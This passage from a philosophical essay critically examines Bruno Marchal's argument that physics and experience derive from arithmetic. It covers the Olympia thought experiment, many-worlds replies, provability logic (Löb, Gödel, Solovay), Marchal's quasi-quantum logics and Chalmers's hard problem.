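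Another reply is that Olympia does not compute. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that in a genuine computation the input must actively cause what the machine does. The water in Olympia's troughs does not drive the arm. If Olympia is not computing, the sufficiency claim does not imply that it has a toothache, and there is no conflict. Maudlin has some sympathy with this emphasis on causes, since he thinks that theories of mind should address the causal structure behind behaviour, and that computationalists have abstracted too far from it. The reply is more damaging for Marchal than for Maudlin, because if computation requires active physical causes, arithmetic alone does not compute anything.

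In *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, Colin Klein (2015) accepts that Olympia computes but argues that it is one of Turing's oracle machines, which can consult a source of ready-made answers during a calculation. He puts machines that merely reproduce a fixed series of changes in this class, even if they would behave like ordinary Turing machines under other inputs. He classifies machines by their basic operations, which he identifies as the most elementary places where one could intervene in the process. On this classification, results about Olympia do not undermine arguments about Turing machines and their equivalents.

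Klein's objection gives a computationalist a good reason to deny that Olympia has the toothache. One could respond that Olympia's stored answers come from an ordinary computation, so it computes nothing that Klara could not, but the two reach their outputs in very different ways, which may matter to experience. The objection requires a narrower computationalism than one that counts any machine that responds correctly as running the program.

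In the discussion that LizR started, Brent Meeker questioned the idea of an isolated dream. He argued that being conscious means being conscious *of* something, and that thoughts get their meaning from a world in which the thinker could act. LizR suggested simulating the world as well. Meeker thought this made the result much less radical, because the dreamer's brain would then be active within the simulated world, even if the simulation looked inert from ours.

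### A universe that branches

Standish finds that the conflict arises only if there is a single universe. If Everett's many-worlds theory is true, in some branches of the universe Olympia's troughs contain the wrong amount of water, so the floats move and the spare Klaras run. Noise and hardware errors will affect even a program with no input in some branches. So the extra machinery is not idle in every branch, and a materialist can still say that the toothache depends on physical activity.

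He also suggests that people who doubt the other branches exist could conclude that perhaps a program can be conscious only if it receives input that no program could generate, such as random noise. Programs that run without input, like the ones in both thought experiments, would then have no experience. Ordinary dreams would not be a counterexample, since a sleeping animal's brain processes its own random noise.

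Standish does not think that branching lets the materialist avoid the conclusion. A multiverse is in effect a huge quantum computer, and he argues that every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it, so it is big enough for the seventh step. The eighth step covers the case of a single small universe.

Telmo Menezes questioned the second half of this dilemma in a comment on Standish's blog post *Movie Graph Argument Revisted*. He was not convinced that many worlds amount to the part of the dovetailer that supports human experience. Standish replied that all solutions of the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, are real, and that every possible computation therefore runs in some universe.

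Many-worlds does not normally make such a strong claim, because it describes one solution with many branches. The seventh step also requires weights that come from computation alone, but in a physical multiverse quantum mechanics already supplies the weights. Matter could still determine which experiences are common, even if all of them occur somewhere.

### Whether arithmetic can replace the machine

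Giving up physical supervenience because of the film or Olympia means accepting that the physical activity at one place and time does not fix an experience. Experience might still need a physical machine, because it could depend on the machine's idle structure too, or on some original run elsewhere.

Marchal attaches experience to types of computation. He argues that only a type has a definite relation to everything the computation would do under other inputs. He concludes that nobody can tell from the inside whether their computation is physical, simulated or purely arithmetical.

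Arithmetic contains computations through its true sentences of the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a machine can check P for any given n. For example, "Program 50 takes at least a thousand steps" can be put in this form, because a single number can encode a complete record of the thousand steps, which a machine can check line by line. By arithmetical realism, the sentence is true or false whether or not anyone runs the program. The true sentences of this form cover everything the dovetailer does, and Marchal says they *emulate* it.

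Critics deny that true statements run anything. In the online discussion *Aristotle the Nitwit*, one of them asks how a machine can exist without matter that obeys the laws of physics, and is not persuaded when Marchal points to the true sentences. Marchal must also explain why a number that encodes a dream is a better candidate for producing an experience than a film of the dream. He answers that a computation is a logical relation and needs no physical assumption. Arithmetic includes truths about what the program does with every input, whereas the film records only one series of states. This distinguishes arithmetic from the film, but it doesn't show that mathematical truths are enough to produce an experience.

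Replying to Rudnyi's (2017) Everything List post, *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness*, Marchal wrote that he had found a way to stop his own argument at the seventh step. The argument would never assume a fundamental physical universe, and would explain at that step that arithmetic implements all computations, which he says follows from standard textbooks. David Nyman added that objecting to the lack of a physical computer begs the question, because what is "actual" is the issue under discussion, and Marchal agreed.

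Marchal also recalled an old objection by Peter Jones, that only a computation supported by fundamental matter can be conscious. He compared this to the position of a creationist who accepts the evidence for evolution but insists that God was needed to make it possible. The comparison would be fair if arithmetic already explained the physical world as well as evolution explains species, but that depends on solving the body problem. Marchal's appeal to Occam's razor in *The Amoeba's Secret* depends on the same condition. He argues there that if the laws of physics followed from computation alone, nobody would need to assume a concrete universe as well.

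Meeker, who took part in the 2017 discussion too, found it quite plausible that consciousness is a set of physical relations, and pointed out that something physical always does the arithmetic. The shortcut gives him no reason to change his mind, because the textbook result is only that arithmetic can represent every computation, and whether representing a computation is enough for experience is a philosophical question. The "yes doctor" assumption doesn't settle that question either, since the patient agrees to a computer that actually runs. Unless the eighth step works, a materialist who accepts the assumption has been given no reason to think experience can occur without a physical computer.

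## Deriving physics from self-reference, and what remains of the hard problem

Even if arithmetic needs no physical computer, solving the body problem still requires the missing weights. In the second part of the 2004 statement, Marchal sets most of that difficulty aside and asks only which predictions are certain.

The coffee in Washington and Moscow is an example, because every copy gets some. There also has to be at least one copy. If both machines broke down, it would still be true that every copy got coffee, but only because there were no copies. Marchal's third condition is that the universal dovetailer can reach the states in which the prediction comes true.

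Marchal then replaces the traveller with a machine that proves theorems of arithmetic. The machine uses classical logic and mathematical induction, and proves nothing false. He describes his method as interviewing the machine, and counts it as believing whatever it asserts. He replaces the traveller's possible futures with the machine's consistent extensions, which are the ways of adding statements to its theorems without producing a contradiction. The machine can already prove any statement that holds in all of these extensions.

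This is a large step, because a copy in Washington learns something about its surroundings, whereas an extension of arithmetic may only settle a statement about numbers, possibly wrongly. Marchal says one can show that the dovetailer's endless computations correspond to such extensions, but he doesn't give the proof in his 2004 paper.

### What the machine can prove about itself

Bp means "the machine proves p", ¬ means "not", and f stands for a contradiction such as "0 = 1". Because a number can encode a proof, Bp is a statement of arithmetic, and the machine can prove things about its own proofs. Whenever it proves p, it can also prove Bp. ¬Bf is the statement that the machine is consistent.

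The machine never proves anything false, so Bp → p ("if the machine proves p, then p") is true for every p. One might expect the machine to be able to prove this about itself. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can do so only for those p that it can prove anyway. In symbols:

B(Bp → p) → Bp

For any p, the proof uses a self-referential sentence k that the machine proves equivalent to Bk → p, which amounts to "if the machine can prove this sentence, then p". Suppose the machine proves Bp → p.

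1. If the machine proves k, it also proves Bk → p, which is equivalent to k, and it proves Bk. It therefore proves p. The machine can go through this reasoning itself, so it proves Bk → Bp.
2. From this and Bp → p, it proves Bk → p. That is equivalent to k, so it proves k.
3. Since it proves k, it proves Bk, and from Bk and Bk → p it proves p.

When p is f, the statement Bp → p becomes Bf → f, which is equivalent to ¬Bf, the statement that the machine is consistent. A machine that proved its own consistency would therefore also prove f and be inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The machine can still prove that if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

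In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that two systems of provability logic capture the general principles of this kind. The first, G, has Löb's formula as an axiom, along with B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq). It yields exactly the principles about the machine's own provability that the machine can prove. The second, G*, adds Bp → p and yields exactly those that are true. The machine's consistency, ¬Bf, belongs to G* but not to G. G allows Bp to be inferred from p, but G* does not, because applying that rule to ¬Bf would give the false conclusion that the machine proves its own consistency. A mechanical procedure can decide whether a formula belongs to either system.

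### Knowing and betting

So far the machine has only a third-person description of itself, as a device that outputs theorems. To get a first-person view, Marchal defines three further relations between the machine and a statement:

| Relation | Definition |
|---|---|
| The machine knows p | Bp and p |
| The machine bets on p | Bp and ¬B¬p |
| The machine bets correctly on p | Bp and ¬B¬p and p |

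All three hold of exactly the statements that the machine proves. The machine proves only truths, so it never refutes one, and the added conditions exclude nothing. But it cannot prove this equivalence, because the reasoning depends on Bp → p. The machine can prove that it doesn't *know* the contradiction f, since knowing f would require f to be true. It can also prove that it doesn't *bet* on f, since it can refute f. It cannot prove that it doesn't *prove* f, because that would be a proof of its own consistency.

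The definition of knowledge as true belief comes from Plato's dialogue, where Theaetetus offers it to Socrates. The usual objection, that a lucky guess would count as knowledge, matters little here because the machine asserts only what it has proved. Marchal defends the definition by arguing that anyone who rejects it is claiming to be able to tell waking from dreaming, which the simulated cities of the sixth step were supposed to rule out.

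No single formula of arithmetic defines what the machine knows, because none defines truth. Marchal suggests that this might explain why some people are reluctant to say yes to the doctor, since a knower cannot really believe that it is any machine someone could describe to it.

Betting is the relation Marchal needs for physics because it contains the first two conditions for certainty. Bp means that p holds in every consistent extension, and ¬B¬p means that p holds in at least one. The second condition also makes betting behave like probability one, because nobody should be certain of both p and ¬p. Marchal mistakenly writes that even G* fails to prove the corresponding claim for plain provability, that p and ¬p are never both provable. G* proves this directly from Bp → p and B¬p → ¬p, although the machine itself cannot prove it.

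### How quantum logic comes in

To include the third condition, Marchal restricts the basic statements to those that a computation can verify, which have the form "there is a number n such that P(n)". If such a statement is true, a machine that tries each number in turn will eventually find such an n. The basic statements therefore satisfy p → Bp, which Marchal adds to G and G*. The logician Albert Visser proved that the enlarged systems are complete for these statements. The formula p → Bp cannot hold for every statement, because taking p to be ¬Bf gives ¬Bf → B¬Bf, which would contradict Gödel's theorem.

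Quantum logic began in the 1930s, when Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann noticed that statements about quantum systems don't combine in the classical way. If an electron's spin is certain to be up along a vertical axis, a measurement along a horizontal axis is still certain to give left or right. In classical logic, "up, and left or right" implies "up and left, or up and right", by the distributive law. In quantum logic the first statement is true of this electron but the second is false, because the spin can't have a certain value along both axes at once.

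In 1974 Robert Goldblatt found a way to translate a minimal version of quantum logic into modal logic, the logic of operators such as "necessarily". Write □ for such an operator. Goldblatt's translation turns each basic statement p into □¬□¬p and each "not" into □¬, and leaves "and" alone. A formula is a theorem of minimal quantum logic exactly when its translation is a theorem of a modal system with three axioms, □(p → q) → (□p → □q), □p → p and

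p → □¬□¬p

Marchal calls the last one the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation". It holds for his machine's bets, as one can check directly. If Pp means "the machine bets on p", then by the definitions ¬P¬p means that p is either provable or consistent with what the machine proves.

Suppose p is a true basic statement. The machine proves p and proves that it proves p, so it proves that p is provable or consistent, which is the first half of a bet on ¬P¬p. The second half requires that the machine cannot refute ¬P¬p. This holds because ¬P¬p is true and the machine refutes no truths. The formula is therefore true of the machine, but the machine cannot prove it, because the second half requires the machine to be consistent.

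### How close the resemblance is

"Schrödinger equation" is too strong a name for Marchal's formula. Schrödinger's equation describes how a quantum state changes over time, and Marchal's formula contains neither states nor time. The formula requires that if one situation is a possible alternative to another, the second is also a possible alternative to the first. Goldblatt's axioms need only this and □p → p, which makes each situation an alternative to itself. Both conditions hold for quantum states that no measurement can tell apart with certainty, but they also hold for people who live within a mile of each other, so they are not specific to quantum mechanics.

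Marchal's logic also differs from Goldblatt's system, which allows □p to be inferred from any theorem p. Marchal's logic lacks this rule. If t is a logical truth such as "p or not p", the machine bets on t but does not bet that it bets on t, because it would then have to prove Pt, which amounts to its own consistency. The Schrödinger-like formula also holds in general only for basic statements, whereas Goldblatt's version holds for all statements. Marchal acknowledges these differences by calling his systems "quasi-quantum". His "arithmetical quantum logics" consist of the formulas whose translations come out true, and Goldblatt's theorem alone doesn't show that these formulas are the laws of even minimal quantum logic.

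Even a complete match with minimal quantum logic would fall well short of physicists' quantum logic, which also satisfies the orthomodular law. Under this law, if A implies B, then B is equivalent to "A, or else B and not A". Kornell (2023) describes even the logic that includes this law as weaker than Birkhoff and von Neumann's. Harding's survey of quantum structures places the orthomodular ones at the general end of the range, and those built from particular Hilbert spaces, which physicists use to represent quantum states, among the more specialised.

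Any propositional logic is also limited in what it can determine. Pavičić (2016) proved in *Classical and Quantum Logics with Multiple and a Common Lattice Models* that the same quantum logic fits several incompatible algebraic structures, only one of which underlies Hilbert space. Classical logic likewise has multiple models, including some in which the distributive law fails.

Marchal has therefore shown that two sets of rules for certainty formally resemble each other. This does not yet explain why the pen falls, because he has not derived a law of motion, a physical constant or a particle. The resemblance doesn't even extend to ordinary probabilities, since a logic of certainty cannot express the traveller's probability of ½ for Washington.

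### Questions open since 2004

Marchal ended the 2004 paper by asking whether his logics satisfy the orthomodular law, the stronger modular law, or something else. Von Neumann had hoped to base quantum probability on the modular law, but that law fails when the Hilbert space has infinitely many dimensions.

Marchal also asked whether the logics violate Bell's inequality. In one simple form of the inequality, the objects with properties A and B cannot outnumber those with A and C plus those with B but not C, because every object either has C or lacks it. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles violate inequalities of this kind. Marchal's logics contain no frequencies, so on their own they could at most violate a corresponding law of logic. He conjectured that one could define a quantum computer within these logics, or within versions that include "all" and "some".

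Marchal's later claims sound more confident. In the abstract of an IRIDIA seminar, *The theology of numbers*, Marchal (2015) wrote that the machine's logic and the observed logic fit together "very well". In *Should we naturalize mind, or should we arithmetize matter?*, Marchal (2017) announced a proof that "shows how to derive the physical laws from elementary arithmetic".

Neither these abstracts nor the 2013 paper's gives an answer about the orthomodular law or Bell's inequality. In the abstract of *The Universal Numbers*, Marchal (2015) still says that the comparison with quantum logic leads to a series of open problems. That paper does contain Eric Vandenbussche's solution, but the solution probably concerns axioms for the logics of betting, the subject of his unpublished 2005 manuscript. Axioms would make these logics easier to study, but would not show that the physical world follows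 them.

### Whether physics could refute computationalism

Marchal's claim that his theory is testable has some merit, because the theory offers a more definite test than most theories about the mind. A mechanical procedure can decide which formulas belong to his logics, so one could translate a principle that quantum experiments contradict into a formula and run the procedure on it. If the principle turned out to be a law of the machine's bets, the derived physics would disagree with observed physics.

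It is less clear what a disagreement would refute. Computationalism might be false, but the fault could also lie in the step from travellers to theorem-proving machines, or in the definition of certainty. In 2004 Marchal found that knowing, betting and betting correctly all led to "bizarre and different" kinds of quantum logic, and wrote that he didn't know whether this was good or bad news for computationalism. He had left the version based on knowing out of his thesis because he wrongly thought it would collapse into triviality. With three candidates, two could fail without refuting the theory. It is also uncertain which quantum logic the candidates should match. Marchal quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's remark that physicists face a "labyrinth" of them.

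Marchal can reply that he did not choose the definitions to fit the physics. Betting is the literal translation of the seventh step's conclusion, and in 2015 he described the thought experiments as attaching a knower and an observer to the machine in a canonical way. If he names betting in advance as the only definition for physics, a mismatch would at least refute the combination of computationalism and that translation, though not necessarily computationalism alone.

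Agreement between the derived physics and observation wouldn't show that we are machines. Marchal mentions in a footnote that G and G* also apply to systems stronger than his machine, so an observer who was not a machine might obey the same general principles.

The same footnote gives the best clue to what the 2013 paper calls our "local degree of noncomputationalism". Solovay also found extensions of G that describe what is true in certain models of set theory, well beyond anything a machine could list. Marchal suggests that if the derived physics covered only part of the observed one, extensions like these could describe the psychology of something that is not a machine. One could then look for the extension that fits best. The degree would be a place in a family of logics rather than a number, and it would measure a departure from computationalism only if the definitions were already known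 to be right.

### Sensations as truths that nobody can prove

Marchal uses the gap between G and G* for experience as well as physics. He treats proof as a model of what a machine can communicate to others, and describes sensations using the principles about betting, and about correct betting, that are true of the machine but that it cannot prove. An observer could correctly measure something of this kind but be unable to communicate it. In the Everything List discussion *Universe as a simulated strange loop*, he calls the theory of quanta a part of the theory of qualia (how experiences feel).

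The simplest member of this set is Pt, the machine's bet on a logical truth, which amounts to its own consistency. The Schrödinger-like formula also belongs to the set because it depends on consistency. Neither is much like a sensation such as the taste of coffee, so being true and unprovable cannot be sufficient for a sensation, though it may be necessary on Marchal's account.

Marchal and Chalmers start from similar positions, although Marchal doesn't mention Chalmers in the abstract of the 2013 paper or in the 2004 statement. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers argues for something very like the "yes doctor" assumption. Suppose that a silicon circuit did the same job as part of a person's brain but produced blue experiences instead of red ones. If someone installed it beside the original and switched back and forth, the person's experience would flip between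 red and blue, but they would never notice, because everything they thought and said would stay the same. Chalmers considers this absurd and concludes that experience depends on a system's causal organisation, the pattern in which its parts affect one another.

Marchal and Chalmers disagree about what computing requires. For Chalmers, a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, including the transitions it would have made from other states. True statements about numbers do not cause anything, so arithmetic implements nothing in this sense. Chalmers can therefore say yes to the doctor without accepting that physics comes from arithmetic. Marchal would answer that this definition assumes the physical causes he wants to explain, so the dispute comes back to the eighth step of his argument.

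The hard problem concerns conscious experience, which Chalmers says has "a particular feel" instead of a role to perform. His switching argument supports the claim that the right organisation always comes with experience, but it doesn't explain why. Replacing causal organisation with provability seems to leave that question unanswered. A machine that runs into truths it cannot prove might well report something it cannot explain, but its inability to prove them would account for the report whether or not the machine felt anything.

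Marchal came closest to answering this in 2019, in a discussion of Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. The puzzle is whether she learns anything when she first sees red. *The Mistake about Mary (in the Black and White Room)* (Thrift, 2019) had quoted Galen Strawson's view that experience is wholly physical but that physics cannot describe everything physical. Marchal agreed that Mary learns something and that physics cannot characterise it, but he accused Strawson of confusing Bp with "Bp and p". Mary gets Bp from her science, but she also needs the "p", which no theory can fully formalise. He wrote that seeing red takes many neurons "+ some transcendent truth".

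On this view, no theory could give a complete third-person explanation of experience, and a machine can work out part of the reason by studying its own limits. This explains why the hard problem seems insoluble. It would explain experience itself only if being connected to a truth in this way *is* having an experience, and the logic gives no reason to think so. A program that lists the theorems of ordinary arithmetic satisfies all of Marchal's definitions. It proves only truths, so by his definition it knows them, and its consistency is a truth it cannot prove. Either this program has sensations, which few people would grant, or sensations require something the definitions leave out.

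Observation would not settle whether Marchal's account of sensations is right. Resch (2021), in *Which philosopher or neuro/AI scientist has the best theory of consciousness?*, grouped Marchal with theorists who consider self-reference the key to consciousness, and Chalmers with those who choose function. John Clark replied that no facts could decide between such theories, because if two of them differed on whether an intelligent machine was conscious, nobody could find out which was right. Marchal's predictions about physics may escape this objection, but his account of sensations does not. Someone could accept every theorem about the machine's bets, even find that the theorems matched quantum physics exactly, and still deny that the machine felt anything.
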